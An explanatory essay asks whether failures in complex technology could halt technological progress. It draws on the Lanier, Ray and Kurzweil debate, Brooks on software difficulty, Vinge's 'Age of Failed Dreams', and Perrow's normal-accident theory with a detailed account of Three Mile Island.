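# Would technological failure halt technological progress?

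## Where the argument began and what a halt would mean

Long-range forecasts of technology usually start from the observation that machines have grown more capable at a compounding rate for a century or more. Critics of these forecasts have cited scarce energy, government regulation and the limits of physics. Another objection is that complex machines break down, and if they break down more often or more badly as they grow more complex, the losses from breakdowns might one day exceed the gains from improvements, and progress would stop. The best-known reply is that failures will never go away but are not severe enough to reverse the trend.

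### The exchange between Lanier, Ray and Kurzweil

The argument took its present form between 2000 and 2005, around the books of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who forecasts that machines will match and then exceed human intelligence. His *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) relied heavily on Moore's law, which in this debate means the steady doubling of the computing power that a given sum of money buys. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked this way of thinking in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), published on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate, and dated September 2000 in excerpts later carried on Kurzweil's website. Lanier accepted the trend in hardware but argued that software does not follow it, because software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". That autumn the two men spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta,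 and Lanier added a sequel, *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), questioning whether Kurzweil's charts show a single trend at all. Kurzweil replied in July 2001, in *One Half of an Argument*, that plenty of complex software hardly ever breaks down, and that engineers immersed in today's difficulties tend to misjudge the long run.

Thomas Ray, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, worked on evolving programs inside computers. In his essay *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, he pointed to satellites, space shuttles, the Pentium chip and operating systems, which he said already had "alarming failure rates". He doubted that people could manage programs much larger than those of the day. The essay appeared in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a 2002 collection of writing by Kurzweil and his critics.

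Kurzweil answered both men together in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), under the heading "The Criticism from Failure Rates", one of fourteen criticisms in the chapter. He replied that the systems that land aircraft and monitor intensive-care patients almost never malfunction, and that every complex process is imperfect, including human intelligence. His reply is three short paragraphs after a quotation from Ray, and he dealt with the slow progress of software under a separate heading. This left the terms loose, since neither he nor his critics said how many failures would be too many or exactly what they would end.

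### Faults and failures

Reliability engineers use more precise terms for failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the underlying cause. It leads to a failure through an error, which is a wrong internal state that may or may not affect the service.

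A smoke alarm shows the difference. Suppose a contact between its battery and its siren has corroded. That is a fault, and the alarm can hang on the ceiling with it for years while nobody notices anything wrong. One night there is smoke, the sensor reacts, no current reaches the siren, and the alarm stays silent. The silence is the failure. Until that night the corroded contact was a latent fault, one already present in a working system but not yet triggered. (Avižienis and colleagues use the word "dormant".)

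The distinction between faults and failures matters because the two sides of the debate tend to cite different ones, and both can be right about the same system. Critics who observe that large programs are full of bugs are counting faults, many of which never cause a failure. Automatic landing systems almost never malfunction, as defenders point out, but they could still contain faults that cause failures only under certain conditions.

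Avižienis and colleagues also define a dependable system as one that can avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Ray's phrase "failure rates" concerns frequency. Severity is a separate quantity, so a low failure rate does not settle whether technology could fail so badly that it does not recover.

### The trend and how to measure it

"The trend" here means the long-run growth of technological capability. Capability has no natural unit, so forecasters usually use computing per dollar as a stand-in. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts this for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, as the number of calculations per second that one dollar buys after inflation. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, fitted an exponential curve to the data and estimated that the performance per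 dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a range of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's chips illustrate how such gains arise. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016, but does roughly 200 times as much computation.

At 49% a year, computing per dollar doubles about every 21 months. In 2000, Lanier treated a doubling about every year and a half as common knowledge. The two figures are for different chips and don't cover the years in between, but today's pace is still roughly the one that alarmed and excited people a quarter of a century ago.

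Growth of this kind produces a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and since nearly every chart in the debate is logarithmic it is worth seeing why. Start with 100 units of computing per dollar and add 49% each year. The sequence runs 100, 149, 222, 331, 493. The yearly gains get larger (49, then 73, then 109, then 162), so on ordinary graph paper the curve bends upward ever more steeply. A logarithmic scale spaces numbers by ratio: the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. Each year's figure is 1.49 times the last, the ratio never changes, and so each year climbs the same distance. In symbols, if C₀ is the starting value and g the growth rate, then after t years

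C(t) = C₀(1 + g)ᵗ, and so log C(t) = log C₀ + t · log(1 + g).

The second equation describes a straight line whose slope depends only on the growth rate.

Such charts show a steady rate well but make setbacks hard to see. A fall by half takes up less than a third of the distance between one power of ten and the next. On a chart that spans a dozen powers of ten, a reader could easily miss a fall that was obvious to the people who lived through it.

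Computing per dollar has a more specific weakness. The Our World in Data series counts the purchase price of the hardware but leaves out electricity, cooling, buildings, and whatever users lose when the systems running on that hardware fail. Reliability could therefore get steadily worse without changing the trend. The series would show progress even in the future Lanier imagined, "a planet of helpdesks" where hardware keeps improving, software stays mediocre, and almost everyone alive is busy looking after the computers.

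Output per person, the value of everything an economy produces divided by its population, is a better guide there, because people produce less of anything else during hours lost to outages and repairs. It is also slower and noisier, and it changes for reasons unrelated to technology, such as wars and changes in how many people work. Neither measure is sufficient alone, so a claim that failure has stopped progress would be most convincing if both went flat.

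Lanier also objected that whoever draws the chart chooses the points. Someone who plotted Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and then the lost Mars probes of the late 1990s could make space exploration appear to be winding down. Lanier did not believe that extrapolation and thought Kurzweil's no better. Kurzweil answered that adding more machines to his charts only made the pattern clearer, and asked whether anyone could name a calculating device from 1901 that offered better value than one from 2001. This is a good answer for computing, but it does not carry over to technology as a whole, where there is no agreed list of points to add.

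### Slower growth, the end of one technology, and a halt

Three different outcomes tend to pass under the name of "the end of progress".

Growth can slow without halting. If the yearly improvement in computing per dollar fell from 49% to 10%, computing per dollar would increase by a factor of 2.6 over a decade instead of 54. Many forecasts would be wrong and many investors would be ruined.

A single technology can also end, because it reaches its physical limits or because people give it up. Kurzweil made this central to his account of progress. Each technology, he argued, follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off as its potential runs out. Engineers could shrink vacuum tubes only so far before the tubes lost their vacuum, and then transistors, which work on a different principle, took over. He counted five such stages in computing, from electromechanical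 calculators to integrated circuits, and held that the long exponential is the sum of the S-curves. On this account, the end of a technology is a normal part of the trend. But the account depends on a successor appearing each time, and five successes do not guarantee a sixth. Lanier offered the dinosaurs as a counterexample, since the evolutionary race to greater size stopped and was followed by races for other things.

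Here, a halt means a lasting end to the whole trend, in which no successor takes over and capability stays flat or falls. A decisive failure is one failure, or a run of them, large enough to cause a halt.

Even a terrible loss need not halt progress, though the time needed to recover depends heavily on what is being measured. Suppose a disaster wiped out half the gains in computing per dollar, and growth then resumed at 49% a year. Recovery would take 21 months. After a loss of nine-tenths, it would take a little under six years. If the same losses fell on output per person, in an economy growing at 2% a year, recovery would take 35 years and about 116 years respectively. On the chart, both cases look like a drop followed by a line parallel to the old one. To be decisive, a failure would have to damage the capacity to improve as well as destroy what exists, so that growth did not return to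 its earlier rate.

Neither of Kurzweil's critics predicted a halt. Ray accepted that raw computing power would probably reach the level of the human brain someday, but doubted that software of matching complexity would follow. Lanier expected "huge and sudden changes" from technology in the near future. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil summed up their position as the claim that high failure rates are "a barrier" to the "continued exponential growth" of technology in general. Even a barrier to exponential growth could mean only slower growth. The claim that failure would stop everything is stronger than anything either critic defended, and it needs its own evidence.

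### Technology that breaks and technology that runs amok

All of this concerns technology that stops working, but much of the fear about advanced technology is of machines that work very well and do harm their makers did not intend. Both worries were already present in 2000. That year Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a cover story in *Wired* about machines that learn to reproduce and improve themselves and then push humanity aside, and about malicious people using cheap computing to design an epidemic. Lanier contrasted Joy's worry with his own. He expected software to keep crashing, and he half-joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots. His serious claim was that the faults that make computers maddening also make them poor tools for causing a catastrophe, and so provide some protection.

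If that is right, better engineering reduces breakdowns but worsens the other kind of trouble, because it makes a machine with a harmful or badly chosen purpose more effective. In Joy's example, more reliable software makes the epidemic worse.

The line between failure and running amok is less clear than Lanier's contrast suggests. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system does exactly what its specification requires but the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast may meet its specification, but its owner will still take the battery out. Some cases of running amok are failures of this kind, in which every component works but the instructions are wrong. A deliberate attack with a working weapon is not, because the weapon does what its user wants. The distinction matters most for judging how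 severe the worst cases could be, because records of crashes and outages are a fair guide to how technology breaks but offer almost no guidance on how a powerful technology might do damage while working normally.

### Four views and the facts that divide them

Positions on whether failure could halt progress fall into four groups.

- Software complexity will stall progress, because programs become unmanageable faster than hardware improves.
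- Accidents in complex systems are inevitable, because their parts interact in ways that no designer can foresee; the sociologist Charles Perrow gave this view its classic form.
- Failures are permanent but not decisive, because people repair, replace and learn faster than things break. This is Kurzweil's position.
- One large failure could be enough, whatever the record of small ones, because a sufficiently severe event would destroy the means of recovery.

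Some of these four views are compatible. Someone can agree with Perrow that serious accidents will keep happening and with Kurzweil that they will not stop the trend. The view about software complexity does conflict with Kurzweil's, because they disagree about ordinary failures and their effects. The view that one failure could be enough to halt progress concerns rare, extreme cases, so it could be true even if Kurzweil is right about everything that has happened so far.

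Four factual questions bear on the choice. The first is whether engineers can build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. If they can, at a bearable cost, then more parts need not mean more failures, and the complexity argument loses its main mechanism. The second is whether errors accumulate over long tasks in a way that limits AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of work on their own. This matters because forecasts of rapid progress now assume that such agents will do much of the work. The third, closely related, is whether AI is making software in general more or less reliable. The fourth is whether breakdowns have ever reversed technological progress, and whether the societies that lost techniques got them back.

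## The view that software complexity will stall progress

Lanier complained in 2000 that processors kept getting faster while the programs running on them got slower. "If anything, there's a reverse Moore's Law observable in software," he wrote, meaning that programs grow until they use up whatever speed and memory engineers provide. His example for non-technical readers was a program on his laptop that indexed his files so that he could search their contents. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. Ten years later, on a far better machine, he had to leave it running overnight.

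Kurzweil replied that anyone who thought old software was better should try using it. In 1985, he recalled, a $5,000 speech-recognition program recognized 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training. If programs still felt slow, he argued, it was because users kept asking them to do more. Kurzweil was right that software had improved, and Lanier had half conceded this by admitting that speech recognition and translation had got better. But Lanier's argument can hold even if software improves, as long as the difficulty of building it grows faster with size than better hardware can make up for.

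### Human error or the nature of software

Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes, or whether the difficulty is "intrinsic to the nature of software itself". Better training and tools should fix the problem if people are its cause, but faster chips will not remove an intrinsic difficulty. He called this the most important question about the future of mankind, if forecasts like Kurzweil's had any credibility at all, and gave several reasons for suspecting that the difficulty is intrinsic.

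One argument for this view is mathematical. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. For example, a program that compares every file on a computer with every other must check 499,500 pairs for a thousand files and 1,999,000 for two thousand, about four times as many. When processors double in speed, storage also doubles, and people fill it. The computer then has four times the work and only twice the speed, so the job takes twice as long. After three such rounds, a job that took one hour takes eight. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only where nobody has a better method. A good sorting method, for instance, takes only slightly more than twice as long when the list doubles in length.

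Different parts of a computer also improve at different rates. Lanier blamed part of his indexing trouble on disks, which had grown faster than the connections to them, so data queued up. Larger programs also tend to contain more old code written for other purposes, and the pieces conflict in small ways that someone has to track down. Finally, programmers are in a hurry. Planning ahead to spare the next programmer trouble is slow and expensive, and the pace of hardware pushes companies to release new versions quickly. Lanier thought this last problem might arise "even if non-human agents were writing the code", which people can now test because AI writes a good deal of code.

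His remaining reason was an analogy with evolution, for which he claimed only "metaphorical support". If species are programs, nature has a software crisis too. Evolution has improved its own methods, for example by introducing sex, but it is still very slow, perhaps because workable variations of a very complicated system are hard to find. Germs adapt to new drugs quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Lanier saw the same pattern in computers, where applications change quickly but the operating systems beneath them hardly change. In every example he knew, "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". He therefore doubted that a fast-learning program would one day rewrite the slow layers beneath it.

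The analogy with biological evolution is weakest here. Evolution has no plan, and every intermediate form has to survive. Programmers can design a change to a deep layer of software, test it in private and then make it everywhere at once. Nothing in biology corresponds to this, although such changes are hard and programmers often put them off.

### Essential and accidental difficulties

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gave a more careful answer fourteen years before Lanier asked the question. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of programming into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as slow machines and awkward programming languages. Essential difficulties come from the task itself, which is to work out exactly what the program must do in every case and how its parts fit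 together. A payroll program, for example, has to follow the tax law, however arbitrary, and change whenever the law does, no matter what language it is written in.

Brooks also explained why size causes more problems in software than in other things people build. A bigger building mostly has more of the same bricks and beams. In a program, programmers merge parts that are alike into one and reuse it, so a bigger program has more *different* parts. These parts interact, and the complexity of the whole grows much faster than the number of parts.

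He then put a limit on what better tools could achieve. If a share *a* of all effort goes on accidental difficulties, a perfect tool that removed them entirely would multiply productivity by

1 / (1 − a).

If half of the effort is accidental, eliminating that half gives a twofold gain. A tenfold gain is possible only if at least nine-tenths of the effort is accidental. Brooks thought that earlier inventions, especially high-level programming languages, had already removed the worst of the accidental difficulties. He concluded that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, and that nobody should ever expect software to make twofold gains every two years, as hardware did.

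This result is pessimistic only by comparison with hardware, which Brooks thought was the exception. He wrote that no other technology since civilization began had improved its value for money a millionfold in thirty years. He expected steady, disciplined work to yield a tenfold gain in software eventually. He also suggested avoiding the difficulty of writing software by buying it. If a thousand customers use one program, the essential work needs doing only once, and its developers are in effect a thousand times as productive.

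Kurzweil's estimate is within Brooks's limit. Kurzweil put the doubling time of software productivity at about six years, or a little more than a threefold gain per decade, against one year for the price-performance of processors. As evidence, he said that three or four people could now do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. This is roughly a tenfold gain, or a doubling every seven or eight years. The optimist and the sceptic largely agreed about the pace, but differed over whether software improving at that pace could ever produce a machine as capable as a person.

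### How large programs became

Ray wrote that the most complex software of his day, in operating systems and telecommunications, contained tens of millions of lines of code. He thought it unlikely "at present" that people could produce and manage software with hundreds of millions or billions of lines. *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development* (Sky Lemon, 2003), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, quotes Lanier's prediction that without a different way of creating software, nobody would write programs of more than about 10 million lines, however fast processors became. This limit is lower than Ray's, and the software Ray described had already exceeded it.

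By January 2015 Google's main repository, where its programmers keep their shared code, held about two billion lines, according to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*. More than 25,000 developers used it. On a typical working day they made 16,000 changes and automated systems made another 24,000. In 2014 the changes made each week touched about 15 million lines, roughly as many as in the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

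Ray could fairly object, though, that Google's repository holds thousands of separate products rather than one program. The code behind one business is a better test. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) puts the code base of Google Ads at more than 500 million lines, well inside the range that Ray thought unmanageable. Even this code depends on layers of software that other people maintain, as do most large programs. Slashdot readers made the same point against Lanier in 2003, and one added that two linked programs of 10 million lines each make one of 20 million.

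Managing code on this scale is expensive. Google found no commercial or open-source version-control system that could handle its repository, so it built its own. People review code before it goes in. Almost every change triggers an automatic rebuild and test of the code that depends on it, and another system undoes changes that cause widespread breakage. With these tools, a developer can rename a function across thousands of files in one operation. Lanier's analogy made this kind of sweeping change to a deep layer look impossible.

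The old code also causes the kind of trouble he described. Google Ads stored some identification numbers in 32 bits, a format in which numbers above 2,147,483,647 wrap around to negative values. This was harmless while the numbers were small but could have caused outages as the business grew, so engineers had to convert the numbers to 64 bits throughout the code. AI now does much of this sort of work. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model wrote about 74% of the code changes in 39 such projects, and that the developers estimated a 50% saving in time. The time saved is smaller than the share of changes the model wrote, as Brooks's argument would suggest, because deciding and checking also take time.

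Ray was wrong about what people could produce and manage, but his claim that the organization of software does not advance at the pace of Moore's law holds up better. Google Ads has between five and fifty times the "tens of millions" of lines he mentioned, whereas a doubling every two years would multiply computing power nearly 6,000 times over the same quarter of a century.

### From failed projects to the end of Moore's law

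Neither Lanier nor Ray explained how bad software could stop hardware from improving. Vernor Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, supplied the missing steps. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had popularized the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which technology produces minds that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect. In this talk he asked what the world would look like if that never happened, and suggested that a plausible reason would be that nobody ever worked out how to write the software. He called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams". It arrives in stages:

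1. Large software projects that try to exploit the new hardware fail in more and more spectacular ways, until no amount of money can hide the failure and the only option is to walk away. Attempts at total automation go worst. Human flight controllers occasionally run aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at the same moment.
2. Buyers lose interest in more advanced chips, because nobody can make proper use of them.
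3. Manufacturers slow their plans for improvement. Moore's law fails, although no physical barrier is in sight.
4. Research on the underlying materials stagnates too, partly because it depended on new generations of computers.
5. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stop improving. People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases, but without the software to exploit them.

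In the fourth stage, the slump becomes a halt. Chipmakers could normally pick up where they left off once demand returned, but this slump also damages the research they would need to do so.

Lanier believed that the first stage had begun. In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality* (2003), he described a "macabre parody of Moore's Law", in which the cost of giant projects, their delays, the rate at which companies abandon them and the losses from unexpected faults were all rising steeply. He gave no figures. Vinge was exploring a possibility that he did not expect to come true, and he still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future.

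The second stage has not happened. Large software projects still fail, but buyers still want better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips is rising 49% a year, which suggests that manufacturers have not cut back their efforts to improve them. Vinge's chain of events also depends on software failures reducing demand for hardware in general, but a company that gives up on an ambitious new system can still use faster chips to run more copies of the software that works.

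### Vinge's logarithmic law

Two years before that talk, Vinge had put the worry into a formula, as a version of Murphy's law that might get the better of Moore's. The greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, he suggested, grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware beneath it. If E is the effectiveness of the software, H the power of the hardware and k a constant, then

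E = k · log₂ H.

Each doubling of H adds the same fixed amount, k, to E. Now let the hardware double every two years from a starting value H₀, so that after t years H = H₀ · 2^(t/2). Substituting this into the formula gives

E = k · log₂ H₀ + (k/2) · t.

Software therefore improves linearly, even though hardware improves exponentially. If k = 1 and the hardware starts at 1,024 units, the software starts at 10. After twenty years, the hardware is 1,024 times as powerful and the software is at 20. After another twenty years, the hardware has grown by a factor of 1,024 again and the software is at 30. Over the forty years, the hardware has become about a million times as powerful and the software three times as effective.

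The formula by itself implies linear growth, which slows in percentage terms but never stops. In the numerical case, software improves by 5% in the first year and by less than 2% in the fortieth, so buyers have less and less reason to pay for new chips. On Kurzweil's figures, software doubles every six years while hardware doubles every year. Each doubling of software then takes a 64-fold improvement in hardware, but software's percentage growth never declines.

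Vinge offered no data for his formula, and it cannot be tested until there is an agreed unit of effectiveness. One candidate is the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which has grown exponentially in recent years and so does not fit the straight line the formula predicts. A defender of the formula could answer that a two-hour task is not twice as hard as a one-hour task, and that the logarithm of task length is the better measure. The same data would then make a straight line.

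### A tester's objection

James Bach, a software tester and teacher of testing, thought that people forecasting a singularity had overlooked the role of testers. In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, Bach (2007) predicted that the singularity would run into a "Complexity Barrier". He argued that more complex technology is more prone to breakdown, and that the energy and resources needed to overcome this would "approach infinity". He also argued that a program clever enough to threaten humanity would need an even cleverer program to debug it, which would itself need a cleverer debugger, and so on.

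The regress argument fails because checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and testers find faults every day in programs they could not have written. The barrier is harder to assess, because Bach did not say at what size the costs would become unbearable. Replying to a reader, he hoped for a gradual singularity in which all the little reliability problems act as a "brake" and give people time to adjust. Such a brake would slow the trend without ending it, so he may not have meant the barrier as strictly as it sounds.

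Bach made a better point about testing. He asked what features an artificial intelligence is supposed to have, how anyone would establish that they were reliable, and how anyone would know that the builders hadn't missed some subtle feature of human intelligence. To answer, a tester needs something like a specification, and nobody has one for a mind. Brooks had seen the same difficulty in ordinary programs. He wrote that even a perfect mathematical proof can establish only that a program meets its specification, and that the hardest part of the job is arriving at a complete and consistent specification.

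### Software that engineers train

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that people would have to write an intelligent program part by part. Engineers could instead improve chips through repetition. As Ray observed, computing power grew because chips held more components packed more densely, while the designs did not become exponentially more complex. Programmers could not improve software this way because, as Brooks said, its parts are all different.

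Modern AI offers a way to make software more capable without writing much more code by hand. The code that defines a large language model is short compared with an operating system. Most of what the model can do depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The model makes a prediction, and an automatic procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. To build a larger model, engineers mostly add more weights and more of the same layers, so they don't have to design each new part. Training consists largely of simple arithmetic repeated on a huge scale, which is also why AI developers could use so many new chips.

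Several people in the debate had suggested alternatives to conventional software design. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that self-organizing methods such as neural networks could make a system more complex without making it brittle. His favourite example was the human genome, which by his estimate holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet produces a brain with 100 trillion connections. Ray hoped that evolution inside computers might succeed where conventional design could not. Existing programs follow exact protocols and fail when a detail is wrong. Lanier proposed in 2003 that the parts of a program should instead recognize one another's output as patterns. Such a system would be "an ever better guesser instead of a perfect decoder", making small errors constantly but catastrophic ones less often. This is a fair description of how a language model works, though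 programmers have not rebuilt their operating systems on the same principle.

In 2000 Lanier also wrote that computers would not become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers" if the next half-century of software resembled the last. Half of that time has passed, and AI agents already do semi-autonomous engineering. His forecast assumed that software would keep improving as it had before, but he allowed for an exception. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome the difficulties without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and training large neural networks was one such achievement.

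Machine learning has not made Bach's question easier. In a conventional program, an engineer who finds a failure can usually trace it to specific lines of code and fix them. A trained model may have no such lines, because its behaviour comes from many weights acting together. Kurzweil had acknowledged that self-organizing methods often behave in ways their designers cannot predict. Developers can now build systems far more complex than anything they could write by hand, but they have to test those systems to find out most of what they will do.

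## The view that accidents in complex systems cannot be prevented

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in certain kinds of system, small failures will sooner or later combine in ways no designer foresaw. He argued that extra warnings and safeguards cannot prevent this because they add to the complexity. He called the result a normal accident, or system accident. Such accidents may be very rare, but Perrow considered them normal because they follow from the design of the system, however carefully people run it.

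### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) summarizes two properties that make a system prone to normal accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see at the time. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage of a process to warm another, so trouble in one place can upset seemingly unrelated equipment elsewhere. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

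The second property is tight coupling, which means that parts depend on each other so closely that trouble in one spreads before anyone can step in. People running a loosely coupled system can pause the process, change the order of the steps or improvise a substitute. None of this is possible in a tightly coupled system, where the only spares are those the designers provided. Perrow placed about two dozen kinds of system on a grid that combined the two properties.

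| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam gives way, engineers can understand what happened but cannot isolate the damage. A university has many unexpected interactions, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Normal accidents belong in the top right cell because the system is too complex for its operators to understand the problem, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work it out.

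### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which began at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. In this type of reactor, pressurized water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water boils and drives the turbine. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow wrote that the trouble probably began with a faulty valve that let water into the equipment that purifies the second supply. The flow to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and reactor shut down automatically. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed after a routine test, so no water got through.

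A reactor's core stays hot after the reactor shuts down. Pressure rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened, as designed, to release some of it. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. An indicator in the control room showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity.

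High-pressure pumps came on to replace the lost water. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates the pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, explains that they took a high level there to mean that water covered the core. But steam was forming in the core, and the pressurizer level rose even as the core lost water. The operators had learned to avoid filling the pressurizer, because that could damage the system, so they cut back the high-pressure pumps. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate. The core overheated and more than half of it melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong.

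According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the plant released only a little radioactivity, with no detectable health effects. Perrow was more concerned with how the accident unfolded. In *Accidents, Normal* he counted four failures, three of which had happened before, and wrote that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced accurate but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. That training covered only accidents the designers had anticipated, usually with one main cause, because the number of possible combinations of failures is almost limitless.

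Perrow's claim that nobody could have prevented the accident is harder to accept, and the best evidence against it comes from his own article. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and the operators found the cause in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its other customers. Colleagues passed it around for about a year and a half, until the accident at Three Mile Island. An engineer at another utility had also described the likely sequence of events. The American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident* treats poor instruments and training as root causes, both of which people can fix.

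Perrow answered that warnings look obvious only afterwards. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and nobody had a good way of analysing them. Experts at Babcock & Wilcox had also disagreed about whether the memo's advice was safe. The company finally sent it out, but following it proved dangerous at another plant, so the company returned to something close to the old instructions. This explains why competent people missed the warnings, but it does not show that the accident was unavoidable. A sensor that showed the true position of the valve would probably have prevented it. Perrow's better argument is that blocking one path to an accident leaves many others open, and that each new safeguard may add more.

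### How safety devices add new interactions

Suppose a system has 20 parts, giving 190 possible pairs, and the parts in any pair might affect each other. Adding a safety device as the twenty-first part creates 20 more pairs and raises the number of possible groups of three from 1,140 to 1,330. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but the designers have to find the few that are harmful.

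In 1966 an added safety feature nearly caused a full meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor near Detroit. A piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safeguard, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted, and the damage was permanent. Safeguards can also change how people behave. Maintenance crews may put off repairing a backup because the main system is working, and managers may run a plant faster because they trust its protections.

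Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, tell the story of the Fermi reactor and accept Perrow's criticism of redundancy. But they think his conclusion is too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that do not need to be connected, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly. These changes often make a system simpler. Engineers can also limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every cause, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink. By 2001 Perrow was recommending some of the same things. For instance, he saw no engineering reason to store spent fuel in pools on top of nuclear plants. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether companies will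 give up the efficiency that complex and tightly coupled designs often provide.

### Cook's account of systems that run partly broken

Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, reached similar conclusions about hospitals, transport and power generation, but paid more attention to why these systems usually work. His *How Complex Systems Fail* consists of eighteen short propositions. Because the hazards in these systems are serious, people build many layers of defence, including backup equipment, training, rules and inspections. These layers stop most trouble, so a catastrophe requires several small failures to coincide.

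The same systems always contain latent faults. Removing them all would cost too much, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. The set of faults keeps changing as equipment wears out, experienced staff leave and engineers make repairs. A complex system therefore always runs in a degraded state, and it keeps running partly through redundancy and partly because people adapt. For example, a nurse who knows that the alarm on one pump is unreliable might check on the patient more often. Cook argued that such small adjustments create safety from moment to moment.

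Cook therefore argues that looking for the "root cause" of an accident is a mistake, since no single fault was enough to cause it. Investigators who know the outcome also tend to judge the operators unfairly. Every decision under uncertainty is a gamble, and people examine the gambles that failed much more closely than those that succeeded. The remedies adopted after an accident often make the system more complex and more tightly coupled.

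Cook argued that new technology can remove frequent, minor failures while creating rare and much larger ones. Because these are rare, operators may make several more changes before the first accident occurs, and by then it is hard to tell which change was responsible. A fall in the number of small failures is therefore weak evidence that the worst failures are becoming less likely. However, Cook stated his propositions as general truths and gave no figures. His statement that catastrophe is "always just around the corner" implies that one is possible, but not whether to expect it next year or in a thousand years.

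### High-reliability organizations and Sagan's test

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others replied to Perrow by studying organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents. They observed two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grid management. They credited the good safety records to leaders who put safety and performance first, constant learning from mistakes and near misses, generous redundancy, and a culture that combines central control with local initiative.

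The last of these addresses a dilemma that Perrow thought nearly insoluble. A tightly coupled system needs quick decisions from people at the top who can see the whole of it, but a complex one needs decisions from the people closest to the equipment, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. According to the high-reliability school, good training and shared goals let an organization do both.

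Dulac and colleagues objected that these organizations are in the wrong part of Perrow's grid. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, restricted what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The researchers went aboard carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay flights in bad weather or send aircraft elsewhere. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini wrote that people in such organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which rules out interactive complexity as Perrow defined it. Carrier landings also have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities. The examples therefore support Perrow's advice to loosen coupling at least as well as they support the importance of culture.

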